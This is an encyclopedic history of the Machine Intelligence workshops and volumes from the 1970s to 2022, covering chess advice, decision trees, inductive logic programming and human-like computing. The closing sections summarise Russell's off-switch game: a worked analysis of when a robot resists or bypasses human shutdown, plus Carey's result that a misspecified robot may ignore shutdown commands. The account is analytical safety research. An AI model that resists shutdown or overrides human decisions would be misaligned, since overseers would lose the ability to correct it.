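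Michie believed the Lighthill report drove the workshops abroad. The dates are consistent with this. The group met every year from 1965 to 1971 but did not hold its eighth workshop until 1975, in California, as an Advanced Study Institute, a type of meeting that NATO paid for. Powell also finds that the report damaged Michie's funding. However, the report never went to the Science Research Council's governing body, so the council formally remained committed to increasing its support. In 1974 Edinburgh also put Meltzer in charge of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and left Michie with a small research unit, without his co-editor or the large department that had hosted the meetings. Disputes among the Edinburgh professors contributed to this, and the Lighthill report may have too. The report therefore explains the four-year gap well, but it explains less about where the later workshops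 were held, since each had its own hosts and purposes.

| Volume | Workshop | Michie's co-editors | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI8 | Santa Cruz, California, 1975 | E. W. Elcock | 1977 |
| MI9 | Repino, near Leningrad, April 1977 | Jean Hayes, L. I. Mikulich | 1979 |
| MI10 | Cleveland, Ohio, November 1981 | Jean Hayes, Y.-H. Pao | 1982 |
| MI11 | Ross Priory, Loch Lomond, 1985 | Jean Hayes, Judith Richards | 1988 |
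| MI12 | Tallinn, Estonia, October 1987 | Jean Hayes, Enn Tyugu | 1991 |

### Santa Cruz and the value of advice

Most of the section titles in volume 8 contain the word "knowledge". The section "Measurement of knowledge" includes Michie's "A theory of advice" and a chapter by I. J. Good. Both concern the puzzle of what a chess player learns by thinking. The rules of chess already determine whether a position is won, so a player with unlimited time would gain nothing from being told, but real players and computers have limited time. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought, without new evidence. Michie similarly saw advice as valuable to a machine because it saves computation, even when the machine could in principle have worked everything out itself.

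In the ending where White has a king and rook against a lone king, advice needs far less search than trying every sequence of moves, and far less space than storing the best move for every position. White can always force checkmate, but it can take 16 moves. White has about 18 possible moves each turn and Black has about five replies, so a program that tried every sequence would face more than 10^30 of them. There are about 250,000 ways to place the three pieces, so a table of best moves is possible for this ending, but no computer could store one for the whole of chess.

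Michie and Ivan Bratko of Ljubljana put the idea into practice in a chess language called AL1. Their advice for this ending amounts to five instructions, which the program tries in order:

1. Give checkmate within two moves.
2. Use the rook to shrink the area open to the black king.
3. Bring the white king closer to the black king.
4. Make a waiting move that gives up none of these gains.
5. Put the rook between the two kings.

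Each instruction has a goal to reach and conditions that must hold on the way, such as not losing the rook. Suppose the rook confines the black king to a three-by-three block of squares in a corner. The program finds no quick checkmate, so it goes on to the second instruction. It finds that moving the rook one file closer leaves the king only six squares, and that the white king protects the rook there. It has to look only a few moves ahead to check that no reply by Black spoils this, and it can play the move without working out how checkmate will eventually come about.

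The Graph Traverser had also relied on human knowledge, but it compressed all of it into a single score. A chess player can read the five instructions, disagree with one and change it. But a person still has to devise them, and they apply to only one ending. In *Machine Intelligence 10* (1982), Bratko described a successor, AL3, and Tim Niblett of Edinburgh presented advice for king and pawn against king together with a proof that it was correct.

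### Repino

The ninth workshop met from 17 to 23 April 1977 at Repino, a seaside resort near Leningrad. The University of Edinburgh and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly hosted it. In *Epistemological Problems of Cognology*, McCarthy (1977) requested the air fare from San Francisco, arguing that the meeting would give him substantial contact with the leading Soviet researchers. He called the workshops "major forums", though he had reason to stress their importance in a funding request. The Soviet Union had already hosted the field's main international conference, at Tbilisi in 1975, which McCarthy also attended. The Repino meeting was much smaller, and conversation was easier there. Michie also valued such meetings for political reasons, and at Repino he spoke in favour of collaboration between East and West.

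Of the 24 chapters in *Machine Intelligence 9* (1979), eleven came from the Soviet Union, ten from the United States, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. The Soviet chapters include work on a walking robot and two chapters on chess by members of the group that wrote Kaissa, which won the first world computer chess championship in 1974.

The Soviet computer scientist Andrei Ershov wrote in his *Preface* to the volume that the organisers neither selected papers nor restricted their subjects (Ershov, 1978). He thought that the new audience led speakers to explain the reasons for their research as well as their latest results. He called the meeting a "festival of thought" and its theme "AI at work". The participants could not say whether AI had one settled approach, several or none, but those in the final panel discussion agreed that the field had found its "second wind". They were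 hardly neutral judges, but their confidence is notable four years after the Lighthill report. Eight workshops had preceded the meeting, although Ershov wrote that it had no history behind it, which was true for most of the Soviet participants.

McCarthy's own chapter shows that logic remained part of the series. Suppose that Pat knows Mike's telephone number, and that Mary has the same number because she lives with Mike:

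```
knows(pat, Telephone(Mike))
telephone(mike) = telephone(mary)
```

Logic normally allows a program to replace one thing with another that is equal to it. If Pat knows Mike's telephone number and Mary has the same number, the program might conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, although Pat may not know where Mary lives. To prevent this, McCarthy treated the idea of a number as a separate object from the number itself, and wrote ideas with capital letters. The two numbers are equal, but the ideas Telephone(Mike) and Telephone(Mary) are not, so the program cannot exchange them. In his request for the air fare, McCarthy also mentioned a rule for guessing that the known facts are all the relevant ones. He published this in 1980 as circumscription, which became one of the main attempts to solve the frame problem.

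### Cleveland and Quinlan's decision trees

Case Western Reserve University hosted the tenth workshop. Thirteen of the volume's 18 chapters came from the United States, and the others from Britain, Yugoslavia, Hungary, Australia and Soviet Estonia. A section on knowledge-based systems shows how far Heuristic DENDRAL's approach had spread. It includes chapters on PROSPECTOR, which advised geologists on where to look for minerals, and XSEL, which helped salespeople choose computer equipment for their customers.

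Such programs, known as expert systems, were slow to build because someone had to interview the experts and write down their rules. Ross Quinlan of Sydney proposed in "Semi-autonomous acquisition of pattern-based knowledge" that a computer could extract the rules from examples. His program, ID3, began with a chess problem that Michie had set him, in which White has a king and rook and Black has a king and knight. The program had to decide from the pattern of the pieces alone, without looking ahead, whether Black would lose within a fixed number of moves.

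ID3 builds a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. It has to decide which question to ask first. Take eight invented positions, of which Black loses four, and two possible questions:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the knight next to its king? | 0 lost, 3 safe | 4 lost, 1 safe |
| Is the black king at the edge of the board? | 2 lost, 2 safe | 2 lost, 2 safe |

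ID3 measures the uncertainty in a group in bits. If a fraction *p* of the positions are lost and a fraction *q* are safe, the uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*. This is 1 when the group is evenly divided, as the eight positions are, and 0 when its positions are all lost or all safe. The first question leaves three positions with no uncertainty and five with 0.72 bits, an average of 0.45 over all eight, so it gains 0.55 bits. The second question leaves both groups evenly divided and gains nothing. ID3 therefore uses the knight question first, then repeats the calculation within the group of five to find a question that separates the one safe position from the rest.

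When the set of examples is very large, the program starts from a small sample. It builds a tree from the sample and tests it on all the other examples. If the tree gets any wrong, the program adds some of them to the sample and builds a new tree. It repeats this until a tree makes no mistakes.

Quinlan later reported that, in one version of the chess problem, describing 1.4 million positions by 49 yes-or-no features reduced them to 715 distinct cases. A tree that classified all of them correctly had about 150 nodes. The more important result for learning was that trees built from a random fifth of the cases correctly classified more than 84% of the rest. Always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 65% of the time.

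Quinlan called the method only "semi-autonomous" because a person had to invent the 49 features, and it was hard to find a set that distinguished every lost position from every safe one. ID3 then chose and arranged the questions automatically, but Michie complained that chess experts could not understand the larger trees it produced. The five instructions for the rook ending were easy to read, but a person had to write them by hand.

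### Loch Lomond and Tallinn

In 1985 the workshop returned to Scotland and met at Ross Priory, a country house on Loch Lomond that belongs to the University of Strathclyde. By then Michie had set up the Turing Institute, an AI laboratory in nearby Glasgow. In volume 11 Quinlan dealt with a fault in his method, its bias towards questions with many possible answers. A question about a position's serial number, for example, would separate all eight positions but be useless for classifying a ninth.

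In the same volume, Bratko and his colleagues used machine learning to compress knowledge. They wrote a model of the heart's electrical system and ran it for more than 2,400 combinations of heart rhythm disorders. The runs produced about 140,000 descriptions of electrocardiograms, far too many for a doctor to read, and a learning program condensed them into a much shorter set of rules. Because the examples came from the model rather than from patients, the rules could be no more accurate than the model.

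The twelfth workshop took place in October 1987 in Tallinn, then in the Soviet Union. Enn Tyugu, who worked at the city's Institute of Cybernetics and had written for MI9 and MI10, co-edited the volume, which Oxford University Press published in 1991. It includes "Inverting the resolution principle" by Stephen Muggleton, who ran Robinson's resolution rule backwards so that a program could learn general rules in logic. By 1990 there was a plan for the series to concentrate on scientific discovery, under a new executive editor.

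## The series under Stephen Muggleton, 1992 to 2026

Michie announced the plan to focus on scientific discovery in his preface to volume 12, dated June 1990. The new executive editor was Stephen Muggleton, who had earned his doctorate under Michie in Edinburgh.

A 1991 agreement between the Turing Institute and the Japan Society for Artificial Intelligence provided the money for the next workshops. Muggleton, Michie and Furukawa (1994), in *Machine Intelligence Volume 13*, report that the Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation paid the travel and attendance costs of six Japanese and six British scientists. The arrangement at first covered workshops 13 and 14, and later the fifteenth as well, according to Muggleton (1998) in *Machine Intelligence Volume 15*. It brought in more Japanese researchers, who wrote six of the 17 chapters in volume 13 and seven of the 24 in volume 15, but none in volumes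 9 and 10. Koichi Furukawa, who co-edited volumes 13 to 17, had helped to run Japan's Fifth Generation project, a 1980s government programme to build computers around logic programming.

| Volume | Workshop | Theme | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI13 | Ross Priory, Loch Lomond, 1992 | Inductive learning | Book, 1994 |
| MI14 | Hitachi laboratories, Japan, November 1993 | Applied machine intelligence | Book, 1995 |
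| MI15 | St Catherine's College, Oxford, July 1995 | Intelligent agents | Book, 1999 |
| MI16 | York, December 1998 | Communication and learning by agents | Journal, 1999 |
| MI17 | Bury St Edmunds, July 2000 | Lifelong learning and discovery | Journal, 2000 |
| MI18 | York, September 2001 | Biology | Journal, 2001 |
| MI19 | Wye, Kent, September 2002 | Reasoning and uncertainty | Journal, 2002 |

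The series also covered subjects other than scientific discovery. Volume 15 has two chapters on applied discovery, six on agents that learn and four on the history of computing.

### Learning rules in logic

Muggleton's own subject was inductive logic programming (ILP). An ILP program receives true and false examples of some relation, along with background facts. It looks for a rule that, combined with the facts, implies the true examples and none of the false ones. Here is a small family:

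```
background           true examples          false examples
parent(ada, ben)     daughter(cleo, ada)    daughter(ben, ada)
parent(ada, cleo)    daughter(dora, ben)    daughter(ada, cleo)
parent(ben, dora)
female(ada)
female(cleo)
female(dora)
```

One way to find the rule is to start with no conditions and add them until the false examples drop out:

| X is a daughter of Y if | True examples covered | False examples covered |
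|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | 2 | 2 |
| X is female | 2 | 1 |
| Y is a parent of X | 2 | 1 |
| Y is a parent of X and X is female | 2 | 0 |

Muggleton's chapter from the Tallinn workshop inferred such rules by running resolution backwards. Resolution can combine the rule "Dora is Ben's daughter if Ben is her parent" with the fact that Ben is her parent, and conclude that Dora is Ben's daughter. The reverse process starts from the conclusion and the fact and recovers the missing rule. The program can then replace the names with variables.

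Quinlan's ID3 needed a fixed list of features for every example, whereas an ILP program can use relations between any number of objects. This makes ILP well suited to chemistry and biology, where much depends on how the parts of a molecule are arranged.

In volume 12 Ross King wrote about PROMIS, a program that learned to predict the shapes within proteins. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and some stretches of the chain coil into helices. In 1992 Muggleton, King and Michael Sternberg tried the same problem with Golem, an ILP program that used Plotkin's least general generalisation. They gave it 12 proteins with 1,612 residues, and background facts about the residues' chemistry. In Imperial College London's data files, these facts include `less_than(polar0, polar1)`, which orders two levels of polarity. Golem's first rules left gaps in the middle of helices, so the group added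 the rules' predictions to the background facts and ran Golem again.

On four other proteins, with 416 residues in total, the rules correctly predicted whether a residue belonged to a helix about 81% of the time. PROMIS scored 73% on the same data, and the best earlier result for proteins of this kind, from a neural network, was 76%. Tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Golem's lead over PROMIS was about 33 residues in four proteins, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Golem also had the advantage that a biologist could read its rules. Neural networks later proved far more accurate, when DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted whole protein structures in 2020.

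### Comparing methods and copying skills

Volume 13 also previewed StatLog, a European comparison of statistical, symbolic and neural methods by six academic and six industrial laboratories. Each method had to learn from labelled examples and then label new ones. King, Feng and Sutherland reported in *StatLog* on an extended version with 17 algorithms, of which seven were symbolic, eight were statistical and two were neural networks. The symbolic algorithms included Quinlan's C4.5, a successor to ID3. The twelve data sets came from image analysis, medicine, engineering and finance.

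No method was best on every data set. In the full study, a simple statistical method that copies the label of the most similar known examples had an error rate of about 9% on satellite images of land, against 15% for C4.5. On data from the space shuttle, the statistical method had an error rate of about 0.4%, against 0.1% for C4.5. King and his colleagues found that symbolic methods tended to do well when the numbers had very lopsided distributions or many of the features were categories. The first finding makes sense because a decision tree only tests whether a number is above or below a limit, so a few extreme values do little harm. Twelve data sets are too few to establish such a rule, but the comparison was a useful corrective at a time when advocates of each method mostly tested it on problems they chose themselves.

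In the same volume, Michie and Rui Camacho wrote about behavioural cloning, a way to learn control without the trial and error of BOXES. A program records what a skilled person does at the controls and treats each moment as an example of a situation and the right response. The method is appealing because experts often cannot explain their skill. But a small mistake can take the program into a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no example to follow.

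At MI16, Dorian Suc and Ivan Bratko reported that such clones usually lacked the subgoals of a human operator and were less robust. The University of York's *Machine Intelligence 16 Workshop* (1998) includes their remedy, which they tested on controlling a crane. Their program first learned the path the operator tried to follow, then chose actions that would keep to it. The new clones controlled the crane better and were easier to understand.

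### A journal and a new editor

Volume 15 came out four years after its workshop. From volume 16 onwards, the series' papers were published not in books but in *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* (ETAI), an online journal edited by Erik Sandewall, who had written on the frame problem in MI7. Authors posted their papers, anyone could comment on them publicly, and referees then decided confidentially whether to accept them.

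This made the papers available sooner. ETAI's *Received Articles for MI-19* (2002) lists 15 papers that arrived three weeks before the workshop. Final publication was still slow. The MI17 issue is dated 2000, but in May 2002 ETAI's *Selected Articles from the Machine Intelligence 17 Workshop* (2000) still carried a request for readers to report errors. Public discussion did not always take place either. The review page for Muggleton's *Learning Stochastic Logic Programs* shows no questions.

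Muggleton succeeded Michie as editor-in-chief in July 2000. Imperial College London dates Michie's statement on the change to 12 July and Muggleton's to 18 July, the day before the seventeenth workshop opened. Michie, then 76, joined a new board with Muggleton, Furukawa, Sandewall, Nils Nilsson, Luc De Raedt and James Cussens. At MI18, Michie spoke about a revival of Turing's imitation game, which he attributed to commercial demand for programs that could hold a conversation.

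By then the meetings were mostly held at the universities where Muggleton worked, first Oxford, then York, and then Imperial College, at its Wye campus. The exception was MI17, which met at a house in Suffolk belonging to Keio University, where Furukawa worked.

### The robot scientist

MI18 came closest to the theme Michie had announced in 1990. Christopher Bryant described a plan to automate part of a biologist's work (University of York, *Machine Intelligence 18 Workshop*, 2001). His group's program, ASE-Progol, used ILP to form hypotheses about what a gene does and chose experiments to decide between them.

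Suppose yeast makes an amino acid in three steps, turning chemical A into B, B into C, and C into the amino acid. Biologists delete a gene, and the yeast stops growing unless they supply the amino acid. The gene might control any of the three steps. If they supply B and the yeast grows, the missing step must be the first. If it does not grow, they can supply C to find out whether the second or third step is missing. Real pathways have branches, and some chemicals cost far more than others, so the program chose experiments based on both their price and how many hypotheses they would probably rule out.

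In 2001 ASE-Progol had run such trials only in simulation. By 2004 King, Bryant, Muggleton and others had connected it to a laboratory robot, and they reported in *Nature* that the program chose experiments about as well as people did. Always choosing the cheapest experiment cost about three times as much as using the program to reach the same accuracy, and choosing at random cost about a hundred times as much. The program carried out the whole cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision, although the group was rediscovering known biology, which made the results easy to check.

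Discussions at MI18 also led to the theme of the next workshop, combining logic with probability. Biological data are full of errors, and ordinary logic cannot mark a rule as only probably true. Imperial College London's *Machine Intelligence 19 Workshop* (2002) includes several ways of doing this. Muggleton's stochastic logic programs, for example, attach a probability to each rule. Nicos Angelopoulos tested how much data a program would need to estimate such probabilities for the chemical pathways in a cell. Limited data were enough for a simple chain, but branched pathways required considerably more.

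### The gap and the return

No numbered workshop met between 2002 and 2016, and neither Muggleton nor the board seems to have published a reason. Funding is a plausible one, because the organisers had to find a new sponsor for each meeting after the Daiwa agreement ended. BT paid for MI16, a Japanese ministry for MI17 and Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) for MI18. ILP researchers also had their own yearly conference, which began in 1991, so they did not need the series as a place to meet. Michie died in 2007, during the gap.

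The series returned when the EPSRC took an interest in human-like computing, which means machines that reason, learn and communicate in ways people can follow. The council paid for MI20, which met from 23 to 25 October 2016 at Cumberland Lodge in Windsor Great Park. MI21 met there from 30 June to 3 July 2019 with the support of a new research network. Imperial College London's *Human-Like Computing* gives the network's budget as £1.64 million over five years. The organisers invited equal numbers of people from AI and cognitive science.

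Participants differed in what they wanted from the subject. In *Seeking the human in human-like computing*, a paper for MI20, Dix (2016) distinguishes copying human abilities as a route to general AI from using them to improve how computers deal with people, and a program could succeed at only one of these.

Michie had long been concerned with this theme, as his complaint about ID3's larger trees had shown. In *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, Muggleton and Michie (1996) warned of severe breakdowns if society came to depend on software that people could not understand. They proposed building programs in two connected layers, one for fast and accurate calculation and one that people could read and question.

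Michie had also proposed in 1988 that the strongest kind of learning program should be able to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data alone. Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested this in 2018. People in their experiment could not work out a relation from examples, but could apply it correctly once they had read the rule that an ILP program had found. In a later experiment with simple games, by some of the same researchers, some explanations made people play worse. Readable rules can therefore help people, but only if they are simple enough to use.

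### The 2021 book and the off-switch game

The two workshops, and a smaller one in April 2019, led to *Human-like machine intelligence* (Muggleton and Chater, 2021), a book of more than 500 pages that has no number in the series. Some of it continues much older work. For example, a chapter by Alan Bundy of Edinburgh and colleagues uses SL-resolution, which Kowalski and Kuehner published fifty years earlier, to model how people change the meaning of a signal when circumstances change.

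The opening chapter, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had spoken at MI19, is about how people can keep control of very capable machines. Turing had considered this in a 1951 radio talk, included in volume 15, in which he imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell argues that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are.

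The off-switch game shows why the uncertainty matters. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfectly informed human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

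The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone, although no rule requires it to obey. With such a human, deferring is never worse than the other two options. But if the robot is already certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*. At an error rate of 10% this is 4.6, and deferring is still best. Above about 43% it is worth less than nothing, and the robot prefers to switch itself off. A more confident robot is less patient:

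| Robot's belief that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the last two rows, the robot that stops deferring acts regardless of what the human wants, rather than switching itself off. The danger is greatest when the robot is nearly certain and treats the human as unreliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also identifies this combination. More uncertainty makes the robot safer, but a robot with no information about what people want is useless to them.

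A constant error rate is rather crude, since people are more likely to get close calls wrong than obvious ones. A common alternative assumes mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With one setting of that model, the human allows the +10 action 73% of the time and the −20 action 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 3.4.

All of this assumes that the robot's beliefs are reasonable. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that if programmers misdescribe the possible human preferences, the robot can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. The game is therefore a good argument for building uncertainty into machines, but it does not guarantee that a badly designed machine will let anyone switch it off.

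### After MI21

Researchers in human-like computing met again at Cumberland Lodge from 28 to 30 September 2022. IJCLR's *HLC 2022* (2022) calls this the third workshop on human-like computing and lists MI20 and MI21 as the first two, but gives it no Machine Intelligence number. The workshop was part of a larger conference on learning and reasoning, and anyone could submit a paper, whereas the Machine Intelligence workshops had relied on invitations. It is therefore better seen as a successor than as MI22. No numbered workshop appears to have followed MI21 by December 2026, and no numbered volume has followed MI19.
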